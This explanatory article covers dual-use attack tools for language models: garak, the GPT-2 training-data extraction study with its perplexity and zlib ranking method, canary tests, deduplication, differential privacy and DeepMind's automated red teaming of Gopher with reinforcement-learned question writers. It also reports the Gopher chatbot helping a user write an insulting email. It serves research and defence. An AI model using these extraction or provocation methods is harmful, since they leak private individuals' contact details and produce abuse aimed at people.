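# Dual-use risks of adversarial example tools: privacy leaks and toxic content from attacks on language models

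## What adversarial prompts, memorised data and toxic output are

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, much of it copied from the internet. As a result, the model can repeat private passages from its training text, and it can produce abuse. Either failure may stay hidden in ordinary use until someone enters an input that triggers it. An *adversarial prompt* is an input that someone has built or searched for to make a model produce output its developer did not intend. Software that finds such prompts automatically is an *attack tool*, whoever runs it.

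The chip company NVIDIA maintains a free attack tool called garak. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to the scanners that look for weaknesses in computer networks. Its "probes" send prompts to a model and its "detectors" check the replies. Some probes try to make the model repeat training data, and others try to make it produce slurs or threats. The project page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 probes. They work on models running on the user's own machine and on commercial services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

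Each run of garak logs the prompts that succeeded and the model's replies. Developers can use this log to see what to fix, but an intruder who runs the program gets the same information. Derczynski and colleagues ask people to use garak only with authorisation, and they concede that its release may at first help malicious users. But they expect the net effect to be good, because publishing attacks has prompted research into defences in conventional cybersecurity. It is much less settled whether language models follow that pattern.

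### How a model produces text, and what counts as attacking it

A model works in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Always picking the likeliest token, known as greedy decoding, gives the same reply every time, while drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities gives varied replies. The probability of a whole continuation y of ℓ tokens after a prompt p is a product:

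P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

The probability of generating an exact sequence falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will produce a particular ten-token continuation about 35% of the time, but a particular fifty-token one only about 0.5% of the time. Long exact matches are therefore strong evidence of memorisation, because to reproduce fifty tokens reliably the model must give the correct token a probability close to 100% at almost every step.

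Most chatbots also go through *safety training*, a later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Adversarial prompts are often designed to get around this training.

The idea of an adversarial input comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. In the classic set-up, described in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), the attacker takes an input x and looks for an input x′ that is as close to x as possible but receives a different label. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see, but anyone can see a swapped word in a text, and the swap may alter the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the altered text also meets linguistic constraints, such as keeping the original meaning. Under stricter constraints,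 the success rate of one attack dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

For example, toxicity classifiers, which score text for abusiveness, can give the wrong label when the input is changed. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) describes how a misspelt insult can go undetected although any reader understands it, and how a sentence that negates an insult can still score as abusive.

Someone attacking a text generator wants a certain kind of output rather than a wrong label, and the prompt that produces it can take any form, from gibberish to a polite question. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, notes that researchers almost always leave the space of permitted inputs unbounded, and that success has become partly subjective because someone has to decide whether the output is harmful. Under such loose criteria, trivial cases can count as successes. For example,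 a model asked to repeat a hateful sentence will often do so, which teaches testers little. Testers therefore need an independent check on the output. They compare suspected leaks with the training text, and they usually score abuse with a classifier.

### Memorisation and extraction

*Memorisation* means that a model stores specific training text in a recoverable form in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Extraction* means getting the model to output that text word for word or nearly so. Extraction is narrower, since a model may have memorised a passage that no practical prompt brings out.

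*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorised text. The tester splits 100 consecutive tokens of known training text in half and prompts the model with the first 50, called the prefix. If the model's next 50 tokens match the second half exactly, the passage counts as extracted. These lengths are a convention, and *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) records studies with prefixes of 32 to 500 tokens. Longer prefixes extract more memorised text, but only text that is already in the model, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. Requiring an exact match also misses copies that differ by a word or two, a problem that *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained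 beam search* (2026) addresses.

This test suits a developer or auditor who holds the training text. An outside attacker usually doesn't, and so can't supply the true first half of a secret passage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage *discoverably* memorised if the model completes it from its true prefix, and *extractably* memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can construct some prompt that produces it. Earlier work had found that many models discoverably memorise roughly 1% of their training data. That figure is an approximate upper limit on what an outsider could extract, and a poor guide to how much one actually will.

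The outsider also has to recognise a leak, since a fluent model often invents plausible names and numbers. Nasr and colleagues counted an output as training data only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with a known training set. To choose that length, they compared the data with news articles written after it was collected. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

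In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model could produce short matches by prediction rather than memorisation. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, and 5,000 similar passages from after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens of prefix, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. Using the newer passages, they estimated that predictability alone would account for a rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction could be good guessing. With 50-token completions, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

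A 50-token threshold is a poor fit for privacy leaks, because a phone number or street address is far shorter than that. Length is a proxy for how hard the text would be to guess. Ten random digits are almost impossible to guess, so a short exact match can be strong evidence of memorisation, whereas a common surname after a common first name is weak evidence at any length. The strength of the evidence depends on how the match compares with text the model never saw.

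One published method uses software to search for an adversarial prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. A strong enough search can make a model produce text it never memorised, and an auditor who overlooks this will report leaks that don't exist.

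Not all memorised text can be extracted in practice. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. They propose calling text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. By that standard, the risk depends on how many queries an attacker can make as well as on the model.

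### How researchers score toxicity

*Toxic output* is insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive text. Researchers use a classifier to judge it because they can't read millions of replies. For most of the past decade that classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower categories such as threats, profanity and attacks on identity. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) notes that Jigsaw built it to help people moderate comments and that its scores are based on outside raters' labels. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the sort that drives people out of a discussion.

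*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used collection of sentence openings from the web, established the usual way to test language models for toxic output. Researchers have the model continue each opening 25 times and score every continuation for toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives the two usual summaries of these scores, which are the highest score among the 25, averaged over all openings, and the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. Both are designed to measure a model's worst behaviour, so a model can do badly on either even if 24 out of 25 continuations are harmless.

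*RealToxicityPrompts* treats a Perspective API score of 0.7 as a 70% probability that the text is toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of text. Suppose 0.7 is exactly right for that mixture, but only one comment in fifty on some forum is toxic. By Bayes' rule, a comment there with a score of 0.7 has less than a 5% chance of being toxic.

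The errors also fall unevenly. Hartmann and colleagues collect findings that Perspective flagged the sentence "I am a gay man", over-flagged African-American English and mistook replies to hate speech for hate speech, while missing implicit hatred. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Much of this happens because Perspective scores text without information about who is speaking to whom. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, the number of openings labelled toxic fell by 49%, though the text was the same. A drop in a model's measured toxicity between two papers may therefore come from a change in the classifier.

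EvoTox, the attack tool in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), uses Perspective's toxicity scores to guide its search for prompts. Any search for high scores will find real abuse, but also harmless text that the classifier overrates, and this matters more as the search becomes more intensive. Human raters are the obvious remedy. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), three people rated each output without knowing which model had produced it. But people also disagree about what is abusive, so their ratings depend on who the raters are.

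Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets Perspective's closing date at 31 December 2026. According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available replacement both has a clear definition of what it measures and lets researchers keep using the same version. Language models can rate toxicity instead, but their ratings vary with the model and the wording of the instructions.

### Who is harmed

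A leak harms someone outside the conversation. *Personal data* means information about an identifiable person, such as a name with a phone number, and that person may never have used the model or known that it existed. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways such data get into training text: somebody else may have made them public, or the person may have shared them for a narrow purpose without expecting a developer to train on them. Data already on the web can do further harm if a model leaks them to even one hostile reader, because the model can make scattered details easier to find and may retain text from a page that its owner has since taken down.

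Toxic output can hurt the person reading it, such as a customer insulted by a company's chatbot, or the person or group it attacks. Hartmann and colleagues list effects of online abuse that include damage to mental health, violence against marginalised groups and the silencing of their members. Much of this harm requires a further human act. If a tester gets a model to write a threat and then deletes it, the intended victim never learns of it. Most of the damage comes when someone sends the threat or posts a thousand variations on it.

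Anybody can write an insult, so a model mainly helps an attacker produce toxic text faster and in larger volumes. Memorised data, however, can give the attacker information they couldn't make up, such as a stranger's real phone number.

### Dual use, red teaming and access

A tool or finding is *dual-use* if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that the term traditionally contrasted civilian with military uses. *Misuse* means using a tool against its intended purpose. So garak was dual-use from the day of its release, whether or not anyone misused it. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that 37% mentioned misuse and none discussed dual use.

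*Red teaming* is attacking a system on behalf of its defenders to find failures. A red team and a criminal may send a model identical prompts, but the red team has permission and reports what it finds, often under *coordinated disclosure*, which gives the developer time to act before publication.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With *white-box access*, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Smith and colleagues call the black-box setting the most common in practice, and it is the access that customers of a commercial chatbot normally have. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so everyone can have white-box access to it, and its developer can't recall or patch copies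 that have already been downloaded.

Keeping a model's weights secret is only a partial defence, because adversarial prompts found on one model tend to work on others, which is called *transfer*. An attacker can use the gradients of an open-weight model to search for prompts, then try them on a commercial model.

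## Personal data extracted from GPT-2

In December 2020, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities showed that they could recover people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before and trained on 40 GB of text from web pages linked on Reddit. They extracted passages of that text word for word without looking at the model's weights, but they could see the probability it assigned to each token, which not every commercial service reveals. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues presented the paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021.

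A language model can predict a small number of training passages almost perfectly even if, on average, it predicts its training text only slightly better than new text. GPT-2's average prediction error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on text it hadn't seen. Many people had assumed that a model like this wouldn't leak its training data, because researchers associated memorisation with overfitting, which is when a model predicts its training text much better than new text.

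### Generating text and ranking it

The attacker first has the model generate a large amount of text, then identifies which parts are copied from its training data. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, in three equal batches. They gave the model no opening text for the first two batches, but in the second they made its choice of the first 20 tokens more random to vary how the samples began. For the third, they supplied openings of 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected themselves.

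The simplest way to look for copies is to pick out the samples that the model finds most predictable. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half, and lower values mean more predictable text. Sorting by perplexity alone worked badly because the top of the list filled with software licences, which occur thousands of times on the web, and with samples that repeated one phrase. Smith and colleagues later reported the same weakness in tests that use only the model's own error. These tests do little better than guessing because short, simple or repetitive text scores well whether or not the model has trained on it.

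Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for text that was unexpectedly predictable. They compared the largest GPT-2 with smaller versions, which have less capacity to memorise rare passages. They also compared the largest model's perplexity with how much zlib, a common compression program, could shrink the text. Zlib contains none of the training data but detects repetition very well.

Suppose an attacker has three samples of about 1,000 characters. The samples and numbers here are invented.

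| Sample | Perplexity, large model | Perplexity, small model | Compressed size | Log-perplexity, small ÷ large | Compressed size ÷ log-perplexity, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See you soon", repeated | 1.2 | 1.25 | 40 bytes | 1.2 | 219 |
| A new paragraph about the weather | 10 | 16 | 550 bytes | 1.2 | 239 |
| A rowing club's notice with its secretary's phone number | 2 | 12 | 600 bytes | 3.6 | 866 |

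The repeated phrase ranks first by perplexity alone, but both comparisons put the club notice well ahead. The small model predicts the notice poorly and zlib can't compress it much, so the most likely explanation for the large model's confidence is that the notice was in its training text. A high score is still only a reason to check, since it doesn't prove that the phone number is real.

The study used six rankings. Two compared GPT-2 with its smaller versions, one used zlib, and one compared each sample with a lower-case copy of itself. The other two used perplexity, one over the whole sample and the other over its most predictable 50-token stretch.

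### What the attack recovered

The researchers ranked three batches of samples in six ways and took 100 of the top 1,000 samples from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for text matching these 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. These checks confirmed that 604 (33.5%) were memorised. The best combination, web-text openings ranked with zlib, produced 67 memorised samples out of 100. Ranking by perplexity alone found 39 with web-text openings, and only 9 and 3 in the two batches without them.

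These percentages measure how good the rankings are, and GPT-2 leaks far less often in ordinary use. The 604 samples are 0.1% of all 600,000. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the other 598,200.

Most of the recovered text was harmless, such as news, error logs and licences. Forty-six samples named individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details. Half of those 32 gave details for businesses, which leaves 16 of the 1,800 candidates with contact details for private individuals. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

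GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in exactly one training document. It also reproduced random strings of characters, nine of which the researchers traced to a single document each. The model had processed even the rarest of these nine strings roughly 120 times during training, because each occurred between 10 and 311 times within its document and OpenAI ran through the whole dataset about 12 times.

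A page of Reddit links, each repeated a different number of times, showed more clearly how much repetition it takes for GPT-2 to memorise text. In 10,000 attempts, the largest GPT-2 produced all ten of the listed links that occurred 33 times or more, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest GPT-2, with less than a tenth as many parameters, produced none of the links. Larger models memorised more, which was a concern in 2020 because developers were already training models a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

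The output also depended heavily on the prompt. None of the 273 passages found with web-text openings came back reliably when the researchers tried the same opening again, but nearly all did when the prompt included all the text before the memorised part. An attacker who already has most of a document therefore has a much better chance of extracting the rest than one who tries prompts at random.

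These counts don't capture the harm done when GPT-2 combines pieces of memorised text into a new, false accusation. In one news story it generated about a real murder, it named a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting as the killer.

### Why they chose GPT-2, and why they published

GPT-2 suited the researchers because the model was public and its training text came from the public web, so whatever they extracted was already online. OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers couldn't accidentally design an attack around its contents. They also did not try to target particular people.

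Carlini and colleagues masked personal details in their paper. One example shows part of a real person's contact information, and they asked that person's permission before using it. They told OpenAI what they had found and released their code, so anyone could run the attack. They conceded that masking offers limited protection once others know the method, but judged that the benefits outweighed the harm. They couldn't contact everyone who was training large models, and they hoped that publication would reach the rest.

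For GPT-2 this seems right, since a web search was an easier way to find the same phone numbers. But the argument that the data were already public has a gap, because the study found that GPT-2 reproduced some text that had disappeared from its original web page and survived only in Google's cache. Also, the person in the example had posted their details as a contact for a software project and had not agreed to a chatbot giving them to strangers.

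The argument is weaker still for a model trained on private messages, and the code also works on such models. However, models can leak training text without an attack. The researchers found a memorised passage among 1,000 ordinary samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Nasr and colleagues later extracted training text from ChatGPT. Keeping the method secret would not have stopped such leaks, and it would have given developers less reason to look for them.

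### Planting fake secrets

A developer who controls the training data can test for memorisation without touching anyone's real details. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, had already worked out how. They add an invented secret, called a *canary*, to the training text, for example a sentence that ends in a random nine-digit number. After training, they rank all the numbers that could have stood there by how probable the model finds them. The canary's *exposure* is

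exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

Nine digits allow a billion possibilities, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30. A canary ranked millionth has an exposure of about 10, which means that an attacker using the model would need far fewer guesses but would still have to search for the number. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1. In one small model trained on financial news, a canary inserted once ranked first out of the billion.

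Google used this test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among billions of word sequences. The rarest canaries showed no measurable memorisation, and those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, too low for the researchers' extraction method to recover them. A developer can use results like these to decide how many times a unique phrase may safely occur in the training data.

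Tests with canaries also showed that some obvious remedies fail. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, did not stop the researchers from extracting the secret, and neither did storing the weights at lower precision. Filtering out text that looks private is worth doing, but it misses secrets that contain typing errors or are in formats nobody anticipated.

The test requires the developer to train a model on the altered data in exactly the way they will train the real one, which is expensive at today's model sizes. The canaries may also be unlike real secrets, as the GPT-2 researchers pointed out. Exposure depends on the number of alternatives, so scores from different kinds of canary aren't directly comparable. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller dataset), adds a useful control, a second model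 fine-tuned without canaries, to check whether the canaries themselves have changed the model's performance. It also shows that exposure can reveal weak memorisation even when the model never produces the secret.

Developers can also test real training text. In its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google states that it found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised, and that the rate was below its detection thresholds. Such a result depends on how well the matching method detects memorised text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimate that comparing strings of characters missed at least nine-tenths of the training data they could extract from one open model. Many of the misses were close variants, such as the same maths problem with different answer choices. Missing close variants matters little for phone numbers, because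 one wrong digit makes the number useless, but a string comparison could easily miss a reworded medical history that can still identify a patient.

### Removing duplicate text

Since repetition promotes memorisation, one remedy is to delete repeated text. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but text repeated many times within a single document remained. Email threads are a typical case, because each reply may quote the messages before it.

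In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) also removed repeated passages from training data. In one widely used dataset, they found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the cleaned data emitted memorised text a tenth as often. These models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, an unusual benefit for a privacy measure.

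Removing duplicates from training data helps a lot because doubling the number of copies of a passage more than doubles how often a model regenerates it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported this effect and found that models very rarely regenerate text that has no duplicates. But according to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), deduplication helped only with passages that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data. This is probably because the software misses some near-copies, and a passage with hundreds of copies has more of them to miss.

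A model can memorize a passage from near-copies almost as well as from exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token passages in books and fine-tuned a model on them. They measured how well a test could tell planted passages from unused ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 for a single copy and 0.90 for ten identical copies. Changing four tokens in each of the ten copies lowered it only to 0.87. Common cleaning software removes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so four well-spaced changes are enough to keep these passages from being removed.

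The journal version of this research, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, came out in January 2026. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) summarises the finding that a copy with 10% of its text changed has 60 to 80% of the effect of an exact copy. Personal data often recur in such near-copies, for instance when the same name and address appear on slightly different forms.

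A developer could delete looser matches too, but would then start to lose text that is merely similar. Matching by wording also misses computer code that does the same job in different words. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) looked at functions for which a model's output matched the training code in this way. On average, these had fewer than one near-copy by wording but 83 by meaning, so deleting repeated wording would leave most of the repetition in place. Some memorisation also has little to do with copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) removes near-duplicates, then tries to predict which of the remaining passages a model will memorise, so that an auditor with limited time can check those.

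### Training with a provable limit

*Differential privacy* is the only one of these defences that comes with a proof. It requires that a model trained with a given record be hard to tell from one trained without it. For a training method A, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 2, one record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. To achieve this, the developer limits how much each training example can change the weights, then adds random noise so that no single example has a clear effect.

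In the *Secret Sharer* experiments, the canary had an exposure of 31 without differential privacy, and Carlini and colleagues could extract it. At ε = 0.65, its exposure fell to 1.1, barely better than chance, but the model's prediction error rose from 1.17 to 1.69. Training also took 10 to 100 times as long. Surprisingly, adding very little noise worked almost as well. With ε at a billion, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy, exposure was 2.8 and the error only 1.26. A developer may find that trade-off acceptable, but the protection has been shown only in the tests that were run, and a better attack could defeat it.

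For years this was impractical for large models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from the start with ε = 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that Google gave the model the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. But VaultGemma performs roughly like GPT-2, which puts it about five years behind models trained without this method. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, against 40% for Gemma 3 at the same size.

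The guarantee also applies only to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google counted repeated sequences separately. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. If one sequence occurs seven times, the bound for all the copies together loosens from e², about 7.4, to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. The same applies to a phone number that appears on seven different web pages. The GPT-2 researchers had foreseen the difficulty of using guarantees about records to protect people, as the law and common sense do, when nobody knows which records on the open web belong to whom.

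Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning takes less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Anything the model memorised earlier stays in it. Deleting that data from a trained model is a separate problem, which has its own attacks for testing whether the deletion worked.

Differential privacy also suppresses rare facts that users want, because it suppresses rare text of every kind. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data predate the Wikipedia articles. Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in more than privacy, but Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's training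 data and is about twice its size, scored 50.3%.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small GPT-2 on invented facts to see how often a fact must appear before the model learns it. Without noise, a fact needed to appear only once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts at any frequency they tried. They used only five facts at each frequency, so these thresholds are rough. A larger dataset can make the noise less damaging, but a hospital that wants to train a model on its own patients' records may not have one.

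## A test by DeepMind that looked for insults and leaked data together

In February 2022 the London AI laboratory DeepMind, part of the same group as Google, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used one language model to write questions for another, then used software to check half a million answers for both abuse and text copied from the training data. They counted 18,444 offensive replies and 1,709 that repeated training text. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 had searched through whatever the model generated, whereas the DeepMind team put questions to a chatbot, as a customer would.

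DeepMind had built the chatbot on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. The chatbot had no safety training, only a sample conversation placed before every exchange, with an introduction describing a "respectful, polite and inclusive" assistant. A current chatbot would probably do much better on the same questions, so the test is now more useful for its method than for its failure rates.

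### How one model tests another

Until then, testers had mostly written their questions by hand, which is slow and limits them to failures they can imagine. Perez and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers in 2016. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

In the automated version, a language model writes a large number of questions, the target chatbot answers them, and a classifier or a text match flags the answers that look harmful. People then study the flagged cases to find out what went wrong. The method needs only the target's replies, so it works with black-box access, and Perez and colleagues warned that outsiders could use it to attack commercial models on a large scale.

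The DeepMind researchers wanted questions in ordinary language. Gradient-based searches often produce gibberish, which no customer would type and which gives the developer little idea of the underlying fault.

Gopher wrote the questions and answered them. A smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, classified the replies. It was fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid testers tried to provoke chatbots. The classifier estimated the probability that a reply was offensive, based on the conversation so far, and a probability of 0.5 or higher counted as a failure. Perspective API did poorly at this task because it scored each reply without the preceding question.

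### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest way to generate questions was *zero-shot*, meaning that Gopher had an instruction but no examples. It received the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and continued the list. Most of the half a million questions were small talk about work, school, family or hobbies, but 3.7% of the full set drew an offensive reply.

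The *few-shot* writer also had five of those earlier questions in its prompt as examples. Perez and colleagues picked them at random, with a strong preference for questions that had worked. If r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, the chance of picking a question was proportional to

e^(r / 0.1)

A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with r = 0.1. The researchers made the *supervised* writer by fine-tuning Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They trained it on these questions only once, because more training would have made the questions it wrote too alike.

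The fourth writer used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out questions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the estimated probability that the reply is insulting. A reply with r = 0.5 earned 0.7, and one with r = 0.99 earned 4.6. With this reward alone, a writer tends to settle on one successful question and repeat it.

To keep the questions varied, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the supervised writer, which was the starting point. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For the next token v, it is

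KL = Σ p_new(v) × log( p_new(v) / p_start(v) )

with the sum taken over the whole vocabulary. If the probabilities haven't changed, the penalty is zero. If training raises one word from 1% to 80% and shrinks all the others in proportion, the penalty at that step is about 3.2. Training then minimises

α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

so a larger α keeps the writer closer to its starting point, and a smaller α lets it chase the reward. The table compares the writers with the human testers from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Its last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are unique, so lower figures mean more repetitive questions.

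| Question writer | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

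At α = 0.3, the question-writing model drew an offensive reply 42% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The high rate therefore largely reflects one weakness counted repeatedly. One reliable question may be enough for an attacker, but a developer who wants to know how many different weaknesses the chatbot has learns more from the zero-shot questions, even though they succeed much less often.

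The human testers relied far more on rude questions than the zero-shot writer did. By the classifier's count, only about a quarter of the offensive replies they drew came after harmless questions, compared with about five in six for the zero-shot writer. An ordinary customer could get an offensive reply to a harmless question by accident, and people who are trying to provoke a chatbot seem to be poor at finding these failures.

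A much smaller question-writing model, with 7 billion parameters (a fortieth of the target's size), also worked. Its zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time and its few-shot questions up to 13.4% of the time, and the questions stayed varied. An attacker could therefore use a model smaller than the target, but would still need to send the target a great many questions, which a commercial service can make difficult by limiting how many each user may send.

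### From offensive replies to repairs

Perez and colleagues sorted the failed zero-shot questions into 100 groups by similarity and listed the 100 noun phrases that most often marked a reply as offensive. The groups showed that the chatbot tended to accept a question's premise. For example, when asked what it would steal, it chose something to steal. To correct this, they suggest adding examples of a speaker rejecting the premise or declining to answer, either in the chatbot's introduction or in its training data.

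The phrases made more specific repairs possible. The classifier rated 82% of the replies containing "an idiot" as offensive, and a developer can block such a phrase during generation without retraining the model. The chatbot also repeatedly told a joke about dyslexic people, which occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data. A developer can delete the joke before training the next model, though this may take more than deleting one exact string, since the chatbot told at least two versions.

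Of the 100 phrases, 37 did not occur in the human testers' dataset, so the automated search found phrases that the manual one had missed. But Perez and colleagues only proposed these repairs. They did not retrain Gopher and run the questions again, so the study does not show how many of the 18,444 failures the repairs would have removed, or whether the chatbot would have been rude in other ways.

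In another experiment, the writer generated names of groups of people and inserted them into questions, many of them hostile. Gopher's replies were most often offensive about white men and other majority groups, and were favorable about Jains and Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues attributed this to the introduction's emphasis on inclusiveness and proposed adding a sample conversation that treats majority and minority groups with equal respect. A tester who listed vulnerable groups in advance might have missed the pattern. However, the generated list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so it needed editing.

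Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 conversations with each of several methods, with up to eight turns for each speaker. When the question writer was trying to provoke the chatbot, its replies were offensive more often later in the conversation, and each offensive reply made the next one more likely to be offensive too. A test that asks single questions can't detect this kind of failure. In one conversation, the chatbot offered to help a user send an angry email, suggested swear words, and then agreed to make the recipient feel stupid. The researchers concluded that a chatbot should end such conversations early.

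All these figures depend on the classifier, which was right about 84.5% of the time on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless replies, nearly 10,000 of the 18,444 flagged replies would be false alarms. Some of them look mild, including one in which the chatbot proposed marriage in response to a question about being asked on a date.

The classifier had also learned to rate any opening message as more likely to be offensive, because the human provocateur always spoke first in its training data. This made the writer's questions look 3.5 times as offensive as they should have, until Perez and colleagues put "Hello" in front of each one.

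It is harder to know what the classifier missed. It checked only for offensive language, so a politely worded falsehood would have passed. The writer, the target and the classifier were all versions of Gopher and shared much of their training. If Gopher learned little about some form of abuse from that training, the writer would seldom have produced questions about it, and the classifier might have missed it in a reply. Perez and colleagues accept that biases in the writer and the classifier limit the method, and they recommend using it to supplement testing by people.

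### Copied text and contact details

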